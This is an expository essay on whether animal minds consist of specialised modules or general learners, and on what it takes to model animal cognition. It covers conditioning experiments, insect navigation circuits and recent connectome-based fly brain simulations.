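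*Massive Modularity* (Villena, 2023) sets out a general argument that the philosopher Peter Carruthers built on this. The mind works by computation, and its computations must finish in a reasonable time. Carruthers thinks only encapsulated systems can do this, so he concludes that the mind must consist wholly or mostly of modules. But his kind of encapsulation is weaker than Fodor's. A module in this sense can draw on anything in memory, as long as shortcuts and stopping rules limit it to a small amount. Sperber (2001) defends the resulting view in *In defense of massive modularity*, though he calls it an extremist thesis.

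These arguments rule out a learner that starts with no knowledge, goals or biases, but not other general learners. Wheeler and Atkinson, in *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, point out that a mechanism is separate from the information it uses, and either can be general or specific. A general mechanism could therefore use specific information. For instance, an animal might have an inborn wariness of snakes but use the same planning ability to avoid them as it uses to find water. The philosopher Richard Samuels similarly argues against Carruthers that a non-modular system can narrow its search by consulting specialised knowledge.

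Wheeler and Atkinson still expect specialised mechanisms to outperform general ones that are given specific information. They rely partly on AI research from around 2001, which is now a poor guide to what general learners can do. Cosmides and Tooby accept that some mechanisms may be general, provided specialised ones surround them. The argument from kin is therefore good evidence for many inborn motives, but not for a separate way of thinking about each problem.

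It is also hard to say how many problems there are. Villena observes that choosing a mate can be treated as one problem or divided into many, such as judging health and judging loyalty, each of which can be divided again. If nobody can say where one problem ends and the next begins, "one module per problem" does not predict any particular number of modules. Natural selection may also reuse a mechanism that already works well enough instead of building a new one.

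### Taste, sickness and shock

For much of the twentieth century, most psychologists who studied learning expected its laws to be the same everywhere. A psychology textbook by Myers quotes Gregory Kimble's 1956 claim that animals could learn to connect almost any response with any stimulus they could perceive. If so, psychologists could discover how all learning works by studying a rat pressing a lever.

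John Garcia found an exception by accident while studying the effects of low doses of radiation on rats. The rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where the water came in plastic bottles, than in their home cages, where the bottles were glass. Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a slight taste, which the rats had come to associate with feeling ill.

In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when licked. They then made some of the rats ill with radiation or a lithium injection, and gave others electric shocks to the feet. Later they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill mainly avoided the taste, while those that had been shocked mainly avoided the light and noise.

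The reversal is important because both groups should have avoided the taste more if tastes were simply easier to learn about than lights. Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper, so the laboratory repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Illness again made the rats avoid pellets by taste, and shock made them avoid pellets by size.

The original experiment had no control groups, and *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) describes the long effort to run the missing controls. The most serious alternative explanation was that illness temporarily makes rats wary of any new taste, and shock makes them wary of any new light or noise, without the rats learning what caused what. Domjan and Van Miller found that both effects exist but do not last. Rats drank less of an unfamiliar sweet solution 35 minutes after a lithium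 injection, but not six hours after.

Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment that ruled out temporary wariness as an explanation. Each rat experienced a light or a taste only once, followed by illness or shock. The next day it received the other punishment, so every rat in these groups had experienced both illness and shock. Several days later, rats almost completely avoided a taste that had preceded illness or a light that had preceded shock. They showed no sign of connecting taste with shock or light with illness.

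Experience with food is an unlikely explanation, because in 1982 Gemberling and Domjan found a similar pattern in one-day-old rats. Rats therefore seem to be born more ready to learn some connections than others. But the bias is strong rather than absolute, because under other conditions rats can learn to avoid a taste that precedes shock.

Rats can also learn to avoid a taste when illness follows hours later, which makes sense because poisons act slowly. Experimenters have not found learning over delays of four to six hours in other situations. Both findings refute the claim that all pairs of events are equally easy to connect, but neither shows that rats have a separate learning mechanism for poison.

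### Birds that store food

Clark's nutcrackers bury tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and find many of them months later. Black-capped chickadees also store food. *Adaptive specialisations of memory in birds* reports that when researchers damaged chickadees' hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, the birds stored as many seeds as before and searched as often, but looked in the wrong places. In later experiments, this damage impaired birds' memory for locations but not for colours.

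In 1989 two research groups reported that the hippocampus is larger, relative to the rest of the brain and the body, in songbirds that store food than in those that do not. This difference looked like evidence that natural selection had enlarged a memory system for one job. Macphail and Bolhuis (2001), in *The evolution of intelligence*, disputed that interpretation and argued that general processes explain learning across species. They pointed out that storing species do not consistently beat non-storing species on laboratory tests of spatial memory. Shettleworth (2003), in *Memory and hippocampal specialization in food-storing birds*, replied that the critics had misunderstood what an adaptive specialisation is, and that nobody should expect uniform results from such different species.

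A comparison within one species avoids much of this difficulty. In 2002 Pravosudov and Clayton compared black-capped chickadees from Alaska, where winters are long and harsh, with chickadees from Colorado. The Alaskan birds stored more food, found it more accurately, and had larger hippocampi with more neurons. They also did better on a test of memory for locations, but no better on a similar test of memory for colours. Differences in hunger or tameness should have affected both tests, so the best explanation is a difference in spatial memory.

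This is good evidence that natural selection can improve one kind of memory without improving others. But birds that store no food also have a hippocampus and use it to remember places, as rats and people do. The chickadees seem to have a stronger version of a widely shared system that can remember the location of anything, such as a nest or a water source. Macphail and Bolhuis could accept that the chickadees' memory differs in degree.

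### Gallistel's many kinds of learning

The American psychologist Randy Gallistel argued in a 1999 book chapter that psychologists should replace general models of learning with specialised learning modules. Animals have no general-purpose sense organ, because detecting light and detecting sound are different physical problems that need different equipment. Gallistel thinks the same is true of learning, since each thing an animal has to learn requires a different calculation. A desert ant, for example, keeps track of its distance and direction from its nest, which is a very different task from connecting a bell with food.

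Indigo buntings are a clear case of specialised learning. These small American songbirds migrate at night, and they learn to find north by watching which part of the sky stays still as the stars turn. Stephen Emlen hand-raised young buntings in a planetarium where the stars turned around Betelgeuse instead of the North Star. In autumn, when buntings normally fly south, the birds tried to fly away from Betelgeuse. They had learned, without any reward, to use Betelgeuse as the North Star, and they could do so only because they already took the still point of the sky to be north.

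Gallistel even regards conditioning, the kind of learning Pavlov studied in dogs, as a specialised mechanism for working out which events predict others and when. But a mechanism that can discover that a tone predicts food, a light predicts a shock and a taste predicts illness is domain-general, even though it does only one type of calculation. Conditioning therefore supports his argument against general learning less well than the buntings' way of learning about stars, which would be useless for learning about food.

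### One rule for many associations

Supporters of a general learner point out that different animals learn associations in similar ways. Learning is fast at first and then levels off. If the predicted event stops happening, the response fades. In 1969 Leon Kamin reported another regularity, called blocking. If a rat has already learned that a noise predicts a shock, and a light then appears together with the noise, the rat learns little about the light. Researchers have since found blocking in animals as different as rabbits, pigeons and people.

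In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained all three patterns with one equation:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is how strongly an animal expects an outcome after a given cue, and ΔV is how much that expectation changes on one trial. ΣV is the sum of the expectations from all the cues present, and λ is the strongest expectation the outcome can support. The bracket therefore measures how surprising the outcome is. α depends on how noticeable the cue is, and β depends on the outcome.

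Suppose λ is 1 and αβ is 0.5. A noise that predicts shock starts with a strength of 0, which rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 over the first three pairings. Once the strength is close to 1, the shock is no longer surprising, so a light added then gains almost no strength. If the shocks stop, λ becomes 0, the bracket turns negative and the noise's strength falls. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues showed that some dopamine neurons in monkeys' brains also respond in proportion to surprise. This suggests that the equation describes something about the mechanism as well as the behaviour.

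Garcia's results contradict the original equation. The rats that became ill learned more about taste than about light, which requires a larger α for taste, but the rats that received shocks learned more about light, which requires a larger α for light. The contradiction disappears if each pairing of cue and outcome has its own learning rate, high for taste with illness and low for taste with shock. Natural selection could set these rates while leaving the rest of the rule unchanged.

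The rat would then have a general rule with specific inborn settings. It might instead have two separate mechanisms, one for poison and one for injury, that happen to follow the same equation. Behaviour alone may never distinguish these possibilities, because both would produce the same learning, so evidence about brain tissue is more useful.

### Is the cortex one learning machine?

In 1978 the American neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the neocortex carries out the same basic operation. On this view, an area becomes visual or auditory because of where its inputs come from and its outputs go. The neocortex does have a similar layered structure almost everywhere. In 1980 Rockel, Hiorns and Powell counted the neurons in narrow columns through its full depth and found about 110 per column in nearly every area and species they examined. The main exception was the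 primary visual cortex of primates, which had about two and a half times as many. Later researchers have found considerably more variation.

Striking evidence that the cortex is general-purpose comes from ferrets. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the pathway that normally carries sound to the auditory cortex. Cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. They also formed a map of those angles, though it was less orderly than the one in a normal visual cortex.

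In 2000 von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested whether ferrets could see with this cortex. They rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light. During training, the light appeared only where the normal side of the brain could detect it. When the experimenters later showed a light that only the rewired side could detect, the ferrets usually went to the spout for light. They apparently experienced the signal as visual, although their vision on that side was less sharp than normal.

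Blindness produces a similar change in people. In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the visual cortex while people read by touch. People who had been blind from an early age made more mistakes reading Braille, but sighted people reading raised letters did not. In 2000 Roy Hamilton and colleagues described a woman, blind from birth, who could no longer read Braille after strokes damaged the visual cortex on both sides of her brain. Her visual cortex had evidently become necessary for reading Braille.

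In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), Tamar Makin and John Krakauer dispute the usual reading of these cases. They argue that the brain strengthens connections and abilities it already had, rather than giving an area an entirely new function. If they are right, the cortex is less flexible than the ferret experiments suggest. But auditory cortex that can already process visual signals must have much in common with visual cortex, which is close to what Mountcastle proposed.

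Other findings from blind people show the limits of this flexibility. Some parts of the visual cortex respond more to living things, and others more to objects such as tools. In 2009 Bradford Mahon and colleagues found the same arrangement in people blind from birth when they heard the names of animals and objects. Seeing can't have produced it, but inborn connections to other parts of the brain may have, for example by linking one region to areas that control the hands.

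The neocortex also can't be necessary for flexible learning. Ravens and crows have no six-layered cortex, yet they match great apes on several tests.

### How much comes from the genome?

Jacob Cannell used the ferrets as evidence in the 2015 LessWrong essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, which contrasts two hypotheses. Under evolved modularity, the genome specifies many complex mechanisms for particular mental tasks. Under the universal learning hypothesis, which Cannell favours, nearly everything an adult brain can do is learned, and the genome supplies a learning algorithm, a rough initial layout, a system of rewards and a few simple circuits.

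The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes divides the brain by anatomy in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). Byrnes thinks that about 96 per cent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum, learns from scratch. This means that the outputs of these regions are at first no more useful than random signals and improve only through experience. The hypothalamus and brainstem make up most of the rest. Byrnes calls them the steering part because they contain inborn circuits for things like hunger, pain and social instincts, and send signals that train the learning part.

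This division answers much of Cosmides and Tooby's argument. They are right that no single measure of success works for food, sex and family, but a steering system can supply a different signal for each. It can also narrow what a baby learns. If an inborn circuit turns a newborn's eyes towards faces, the cortex gets plenty of practice with them and doesn't need a built-in face module of its own.

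The neuroscientist Anthony Zador puts much more weight on inborn wiring. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), he argues that most animal behaviour does not come from clever learning. Spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch and colts can walk within hours of birth, which leaves too little time to learn these skills. An animal that needed long practice to escape predators would probably die before it learned how.

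Zador also argues that the human genome is too small to specify each of the brain's connections individually. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing which neuron each connection leads to would take nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, each worth two bits, so it holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is too few by a factor of about 600,000. Zador infers that the genome contains compact rules for wiring, such as a rule for repeating one circuit many times.

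The limited space in the genome doesn't settle the dispute between Cannell and Zador. It might seem to favour Cannell, since a learning algorithm takes much less space than a list of connections, but compact rules can build either a brain with many instincts or one that has to learn almost everything. Newborn animals that already behave skilfully are better evidence for Zador.

Byrnes can accept most of that evidence, because the inborn skills may depend on the brainstem and spinal cord. The disagreement is about the cortex. Mahon's findings suggest that it starts with more structure than "learning from scratch" implies, though Byrnes allows for an inborn layout of connections. All three writers agree that some things are inborn and others learned, since no learner can generalise without built-in assumptions, but they differ over how specific those assumptions are.

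### Learned skills can look like instincts

Burkart and colleagues, who defend a mixture of evolved modules and general learning, accept that a general learner with no guidance would face the frame problem and combinatorial explosion. But the guidance doesn't have to be a complete module that determines everything from perception to response. An animal may have an inborn tendency to notice small red things when it is hungry, which helps it find berries but doesn't determine how it reaches them. Young animals can also narrow down what is worth learning by following their mothers and attending to whatever their mothers are handling.

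Burkart and colleagues call evolved mechanisms primary modules. One example is the hunting movements that young cats make in response to small moving objects. Practice improves these movements, but every normal cat develops them. Secondary modules are skills that an individual learns with effort and practises until they become automatic, such as solving familiar kinds of equation.

Both types of module are fast and effortless and use little working memory. Researchers therefore can't conclude that a skill is inborn just because an animal performs it quickly and without apparent thought. They would have to know how the skill developed.

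Reading shows how closely a learned skill can resemble one of Fodor's modules. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so natural selection can't have built a reading module. Yet skilled readers can't look at a familiar word without reading it, which is why people in the Stroop test find it hard to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Reading is also fast, relies on much the same region of the left hemisphere in most people, and can break down after a stroke that leaves speech intact. It has most of the properties in Fodor's table, but it doesn't develop without instruction.

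A better test is to compare individuals with similar genes but different experience. Primary modules should be much the same throughout a species, while secondary modules should vary with what each animal or group has had the chance to learn. Burkart and colleagues give the example of two genetically indistinguishable groups of chimpanzees. Chimpanzees from communities that use sticks as tools readily treat a stick as a possible tool, while those from communities that don't use them do not.

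Variation of this kind is good evidence of learning, but not proof that the learning was general. Buntings raised under different skies also prefer different stars, but they learn about stars in a highly specialised way. Uniformity doesn't rule out learning, because all members of a species may learn the same thing from the same surroundings. Burkart and colleagues note that even face perception, a standard example of a module, depends partly on experience.

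### Is the dispute only about levels of description?

Pietraszewski and Wertz argue that the two sides in the modularity debate have been describing the mind at different levels. At the intentional level, a mind contains a person who believes, wants and decides. At the functional level, there are only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs, and the person is the result of many of them working together. A third level describes the neurons. Confusing these levels means looking for something at a level where it doesn't appear, such as a person among the individual mechanisms.

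Pietraszewski and Wertz read Fodor as working at the intentional level, where an encapsulated system is one that "you" can't influence with what you know, as when an illusion persists after you learn how it works. At the functional level, the distinction between encapsulated and unencapsulated systems disappears, because every mechanism takes some inputs and not others. Evolutionary psychologists use "module" for any mechanism with an evolved function. Pietraszewski and Wertz think the claim that the mind is made entirely of such mechanisms is "boringly axiomatic" for anyone who accepts natural selection, and they recommend that evolutionary psychologists stop using the word "module".

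Others had already complained about the terminology. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in cognition*, say that critics keep attacking Fodor's definition when evolutionary psychologists mean something broader. Steven Pinker, quoted in *Pinker weighs in on the evolutionary psychology is impossible paper* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020), calls "module" a misleading metaphor and prefers to talk about specialisation. Colombo (2013), in *Moving forward and beyond the modularity debate*, blames the lack of progress partly on vague terms, but mainly on the lack of agreement about how to find out whether a proposed module exists.

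Egeland (2024) replies in *Making sense of the modularity debate* that the confusion is real but explains only part of the dispute. Many people on both sides define modules by domain specificity, meaning that each module works on a narrow range of information. This definition makes sense at the functional level and has nothing to do with a central self. The two sides disagree about whether every mechanism in the mind is domain-specific. Natural selection does not imply an answer, so only evidence can settle the question. Egeland accuses Pietraszewski and Wertz of moving from the safe claim that all mechanisms have functions to the disputed claim that general-purpose mechanisms are inadequate.

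Egeland is right about this, as working memory shows. Its only function is to hold information, but that information can be about faces, numbers or directions to the station. A mechanism can therefore have one specialised function and still help to solve many kinds of problem. Redefining "module" cannot settle how many such mechanisms a mind has.

Villena also denies that the dispute is purely about words, and finds the theoretical arguments for massive modularity unconvincing but thinks the idea is useful for generating hypotheses. For example, if anger evolved as a way of bargaining for better treatment, people should be less angry at someone who harmed them to gain a large benefit than at someone who did so for a trivial one, and experiments have supported this prediction. These results are evidence for a particular theory of anger, but not for the claim that the whole mind consists of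 modules.

Egeland suggests that the two sides could test their views by checking whether scores on different mental tasks correlate positively. This test is limited, because minds without a general mechanism can also produce positive correlations. The effects of brain damage are more informative. A chickadee that forgets places but not colours after such damage must have at least partly separate mechanisms for remembering each.

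## What would it take to model an animal's cognition?

Test scores and the effects of brain damage can suggest that an animal has separate mental mechanisms, but they don't show how those mechanisms work. Researchers build models to find out, and they disagree about what a model must get right to explain anything about an animal's mind.

### Four standards for a model

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the British neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels of explanation, using a cash register as an example. The computational level concerns what problem the machine solves and why. A cash register adds prices because a customer should owe the same amount whatever order the goods come in. The algorithmic level concerns how the machine represents numbers and what steps it takes, such as adding decimal digits from right to left and carrying. The implementation level concerns the physical parts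 that carry out those steps, such as gears or transistors. A mechanical register and an electronic one solve the same problem with different parts, and possibly by different steps.

A fourth standard requires only that the model behave as the animal does, including in situations that its builders did not use to make it. The model's internal workings need not resemble the animal's. Without the requirement about new situations, a film of a walking fly would meet the standard.

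| Standard | What the model has to get right | Good evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | The problem the animal solves | The animal acts on the solution even when experimenters have made it misleading |
| Algorithmic | The representations and steps | The animal makes the mistakes that those steps would produce |
| Implementation | The neurons that carry out the steps | Changing those neurons has the effect the model predicts |
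| Behavioural | What the animal does | The match holds in new situations |

### How an ant finds its way home

A desert ant wanders along a winding path until it finds food, then runs almost straight back to a nest entrance it can barely see. It does this by path integration, adding up its movements as it goes and then reversing the total. If its movements add up to 3 m east and 4 m north, it is √(3² + 4²) = 5 m from the nest. To get back, it must go 3 m west and 4 m south, which is a compass bearing of 180° + arctan(3/4), or about 217°.

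That calculation describes the problem at Marr's computational level. The evidence that ants solve it comes from moving them, as *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects* (Egelhaaf and Lindemann, 2025) explains. If an experimenter moves an ant from the food to somewhere else, it walks in the direction and for roughly the distance that would have taken it home from the food, then starts searching. An ant that could see or smell the nest would not make this mistake.

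Ants judge direction mainly by the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and distance by their steps. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues glued stilts to the legs of ants that had just walked 10 m to food. On the way home, these ants walked about 15 m before they began to search for the nest, while ants with shortened legs walked less than 6 m. These errors are better evidence about the ants' algorithm than a journey that ends at the nest, because many algorithms would get an ant home, but few would make it overshoot on stilts.

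### Adding vectors with neurons

The insect's compass is in the central complex, a group of regions in the middle of the brain. In fruit flies, about 46 neurons called EPG cells form a ring, and each position on the ring stands for a direction. Active cells excite their neighbours, while inhibition quietens the rest of the ring, so the activity forms a single bump. The bump moves round the ring as the fly turns, and it persists in the dark.

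A row of neurons like this can also represent a movement. If each neuron has a preferred direction φ, a movement of distance d in direction θ becomes a wave of activity across the row:

activity = d cos(φ − θ)

The height of the wave gives the distance, and the position of its peak gives the direction. Adding two waves, neuron by neuron, adds the two movements. Eight neurons are enough to represent the ant's journey.

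| Preferred direction | 3 m east | 4 m north | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (0°) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| North-east (45°) | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| East (90°) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| South-east (135°) | 2.1 | −2.8 | −0.7 |
| South (180°) | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| South-west (225°) | −2.1 | −2.8 | −4.9 |
| West (270°) | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| North-west (315°) | −2.1 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

The sums lie on a wave of height 5 that peaks at 37°, the ant's direction from its nest. Turning the wave upside down moves the peak to 217°, the direction home. Neurons can't fire at negative rates, so in a brain the wave has to be added to steady background activity.

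Stone, Webb and colleagues (2017), in *An Anatomically Constrained Model for Path Integration in the Bee Brain*, proposed a complete circuit for path integration. They recorded from neurons in bees and found that speed signals and compass signals based on polarised light converge in the central complex. Using an electron microscope, they identified cells that might add up the bee's movements. *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* describes the home vector in their model as a wave of activity across two sets of eight columns. Offset connections between the columns compare this vector with the insect's current heading.

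Suppose the ant in the example faces due south and home lies at 217°. One group of steering neurons could measure how well the home direction matches the direction 45° to the right of the ant's heading, which gives cos 8°, or 0.99. A second group could do the same for the direction 45° to the left, which gives cos 82°, or 0.14. The right side is more active, so the ant turns right. When it faces home, both sides are at 0.71 and it walks straight. The wave shrinks as the ant gets closer to home. Once the wave is flat, nothing steers the ant, so it begins to search without a separate rule for searching.

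An insect doesn't always travel the way it is facing, though. A crosswind can carry a fly sideways, making a total based on its heading wrong. Lyu, Abbott and Maimon (2022), in *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation*, worked out how fruit flies correct for this. Four groups of neurons each carry a copy of the heading wave to neurons called hΔB cells. The way their fibres connect shifts the waves, so they arrive pointing 45° and 135° to either side of the heading. The height of each wave depends on how the scene is moving past the fly's eyes. The hΔB cells add the four waves, and the peak of the sum gives the direction of travel.

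If a fly faces north while the wind blows it east, the two waves on its right (north-east and south-east) grow by cos 45°, or 0.71, and the two on its left shrink by the same amount. Their north and south parts cancel, so the sum points east. Any background activity that all four share also cancels, because the four directions come in opposite pairs.

To test this, Lyu and colleagues held flies in place inside a cylinder of lights, where moving dots simulated travel in six directions. The angle between the heading bump and the hΔB bump matched the simulated direction. When they added the four waves at their measured heights, with no adjustable parameters, the sum closely matched the position of the hΔB bump. When they excited the cells behind the two backward-pointing waves, the travel signal turned to point roughly opposite to the heading. Suppressing the two forward-pointing waves had the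 same effect.

In those last experiments, Lyu and colleagues had to read the signal from a neighbouring type of cell, and many of the altered flies flew too badly to use. Even so, few studies connect an algorithm to particular neurons so convincingly. But this algorithm computes the direction of travel, and they only suggest that the fly might add up this signal over time to remember the way home.

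Stone's bee model proposes neurons for every step of path integration, but flying bees may not do path integration at all. A flying bee judges distance by how fast the scene flows past, and at the same flight speed the scene flows much faster near a hedge than high above a field. Honeybees signal the location of food with a waggle dance. After reaching food by a detour, they signal the direct direction but the full distance they flew. A bee that had flown the two legs of the ant's route would signal 37° correctly, but 7 m instead of 5. Egelhaaf and Lindemann conclude that evidence for true path integration in flying insects is weak, although insects that normally fly show it when experimenters make them walk. A model can therefore be detailed at the level of neurons while researchers are still unsure what problem the animal solves.

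### A flexible learner in the same brain

Flies use their mushroom bodies to learn associations, such as that a certain smell means food. This pair of structures can link almost any odour to a good or bad outcome, which adding vectors can't do.

*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) models the mushroom bodies using the wiring of an adult fruit fly. In the model, 685 neurons carry odour signals to 5,177 Kenyon cells, which connect to only 96 output neurons. Each Kenyon cell receives input from a largely random combination of a few odour neurons, and inhibition keeps most Kenyon cells silent. Imaging suggests that an odour activates about 12 per cent of Kenyon cells, or roughly 620. Two unrelated odours that each activate a random 12 per cent would share only about 75 cells, so the fly can learn something about one odour with little effect on the other.

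The learning depends on dopamine neurons, with separate groups for reward and punishment. If a fly smells an odour and gets a shock, the punishment group releases dopamine where Kenyon cells connect to output neurons that promote approach. This weakens the connections from the Kenyon cells active at that moment. When the fly next smells the odour, its approach neurons respond less, so the neurons that promote avoidance have more influence and the fly turns away. Sugar has the reverse effect. The fly is born with its responses to sugar and shock, but it learns from experience which odours predict them.

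Liu compared real and shuffled wiring in both the compass and the mushroom bodies. A wiring map doesn't record how easily each cell fires or how strong its effects are, so Liu tried hundreds of settings for these unknowns. The compass held a bump in the dark in 42 per cent of 400 settings with its real wiring, and in none with the whole circuit rewired. In the mushroom bodies, shuffling which odour neurons connect to which Kenyon cells made no clear difference to learning in 99 per cent of settings. Keeping reward and punishment apart did matter. In 88 per cent of the settings in which the real model could learn, the real dopamine wiring did better than a version that mixed the two.

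You would expect this if the compass performs one particular calculation, while the mushroom bodies sort arbitrary patterns and attach values to them. Liu tested only one kind of learning, remembering whether each of sixty odours was good or bad. The input wiring may matter for other tasks, such as treating similar odours alike. But the large contrast shows that a brain smaller than a poppy seed can contain both a dedicated algorithm and a flexible learning system.

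The two systems also work together. Wood ants can learn to walk at a particular angle to a landmark, which requires the mushroom bodies. According to *Innate visual attraction before, during and after escape from adverse substrates*, ants with damage to the central complex went back to their instinct of walking straight at the landmark. Learned directions therefore seem to pass from the flexible system to the legs through the dedicated one.

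### What a wiring map leaves out

The roundworm *C. elegans* has provided the longest test of whether a complete wiring map is enough to model a whole animal. An adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and in 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections. Researchers have since built many simulations of the worm, including those of the open-science project OpenWorm. But in August 2026 a reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, by Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), still called work on simulating the worm's behaviour "largely unsatisfying".

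The map shows which neurons connect and at how many points, but not how strong each connection is or how a neuron turns its inputs into an output. Most of the worm's neurons don't fire the all-or-nothing pulses that neurons in larger animals use. The map also leaves out chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, and the rules by which experience alters the connections. A map of one dead worm therefore doesn't show how worms can learn to avoid the smell of bacteria that made them ill.

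Liu's mushroom-body model shows how much the missing information matters. Imaging implies that one subtype makes up about 44 per cent of the Kenyon cells that respond to an odour. When Liu set the model close to that value, the version with the fly's real wiring met the standard for learning in only 1 of 120 settings. Real flies learn odours easily, so the model must lack something important or misrepresent it. A researcher who had adjusted the settings until the model learned would have ended up with settings that the imaging rules out, and would have missed the problem.

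### A fly brain in a computer

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) nevertheless got surprisingly far with little more than a map of the brain's connections. They simulated 127,400 neurons of the fruit fly's brain, all following the same simple rule. Each neuron has a voltage that leaks back towards its resting level. When an upstream neuron fires, the voltage moves up or down by n × w, where n is the number of synapses (contact points) between the two cells and w is the effect of one synapse. The direction depends on which chemical messenger the upstream neuron probably uses. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The value of w is the same throughout the brain and was the only number they were free to choose.

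Researchers activated a fly's sugar-sensing neurons in a simulation and checked whether a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, fired in response. The motor neuron fired in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 runs after the researchers shuffled those strengths.

In a harder test, the researchers activated each of 106 types of neuron from the brain's feeding region, both in the model and, using light, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It missed 4 others that also did. Its predictions were therefore correct for 95 per cent of the types, but predicting "no effect" every time would have been correct for 87 per cent, because only 14 types had any effect. It is more impressive that the model identified 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm.

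This is a success at the implementation level, but only for a short route from taste to muscle. The model's neurons fire only when something drives them, so inhibiting a quiet neuron has no effect, which may be why the model missed one of the feeding neurons. The model has no neuromodulation and does not learn, so it responds to sugar in the same way however much it has already received. The result may also depend on which fly researchers map. *The cyborg fly* (2026) applied the same neuron rule to the wiring of another female, and the response to sugar was only about half as strong.

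### Eon's fly and the digital sphinx

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that heads for food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. One of its founders described the simulation as a complete emulation of a fly brain connected to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

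The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The brain is Shiu's model, with the same simplified neurons. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate some of its sensory neurons, and a few of its output neurons send commands such as "turn" or "go faster" to the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord. Eon used only a few and set by hand how strongly each affects the body. Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing. Eon calls the visual system "decorative" because it barely affects what the fly does.

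Eon compares its method to predicting where a car will go from the steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. That is reasonable for predicting where the fly goes, but it means the brain model doesn't generate the walking, which is the most lifelike thing in the video. Philip Shiu, who now leads engineering at Eon, accepted in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that the result is not a full copy of a fly.

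A critical essay, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, asks whether the simulated brain showed the bump of activity that tracks a fly's heading. This is a good test because flies are known to use the bump to navigate, but a virtual fly could be made to walk to a banana without it. If the bump appeared without being programmed in and followed the fly's turns, that would be evidence that the simulation had captured some of the fly's algorithm.

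Brunton and colleagues responded to Eon with a deliberately absurd model, the "digital sphinx", which connected the wiring of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly body. Random connections carried signals from 148 sensors in the body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. The team used reinforcement learning, which rewards better performance, to train an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for six legs. The model walked very realistically. Since worms have no legs, Brunton and colleagues call it biologically meaningless and conclude that lifelike behaviour is no evidence that a model works like the animal.

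The journal *eLife* published the preprint in August 2026 with three reviews. Its editors judged the evidence for the basic claim solid, but the reviewers had serious reservations. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's wiring, but they had not tried one. Two reviewers also doubted that the model was as meaningless as it looked. Worms and flies both move rhythmically, so the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm. One of these reviewers suspected that visual navigation, or a compass like the fly's, would be much harder to produce with a worm's circuits.

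Despite these reservations, the sphinx still undermines the inference it was built to challenge. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila* used the fly's wiring as a network to make a simulated body start, walk and turn, and concluded that maps of the whole brain can directly support control of a body. If a worm's wiring can also drive a fly's legs, walking is too easy a test to show that the fly's wiring matters. The virtual fly in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* walks and flies without a wiring map, under the control of an artificial network trained to copy the movements of real flies.

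One reviewer asked how Brunton and colleagues could have found out that their model was useless if they hadn't known from the start. They could replace the real wiring with scrambled wiring and see whether the model gets worse, but this obvious test can mislead. Liu took a trained model of the fly's visual system and reversed the spatial layout of its connections. This has the same effect as rotating the visual input by 180 degrees, so with a matching change to its output, the reversed model would be almost as accurate as the original. Without that change, it did worse than a model with scrambled connections in all 50 versions that Liu tried. The model's other settings had been fitted to the original wiring, which gave that wiring an unfair advantage.

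A better check is to predict what the animal will do after a change that nobody used in building the model, such as silencing a group of neurons. Shiu's brain model has passed such tests for feeding. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* argues that the field should agree on what counts as success and how to measure it.

### Would a perfect copy explain anything?

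Suppose researchers filled every gap and built a simulated fly that did whatever a real one would do, even in situations it had never met. It would meet the behavioural standard, and also the implementation standard if its neurons matched the fly's. But its builders might not know that flies add vectors. Someone would still have to discover that inside the simulation, as Lyu and colleagues discovered it inside the animal.

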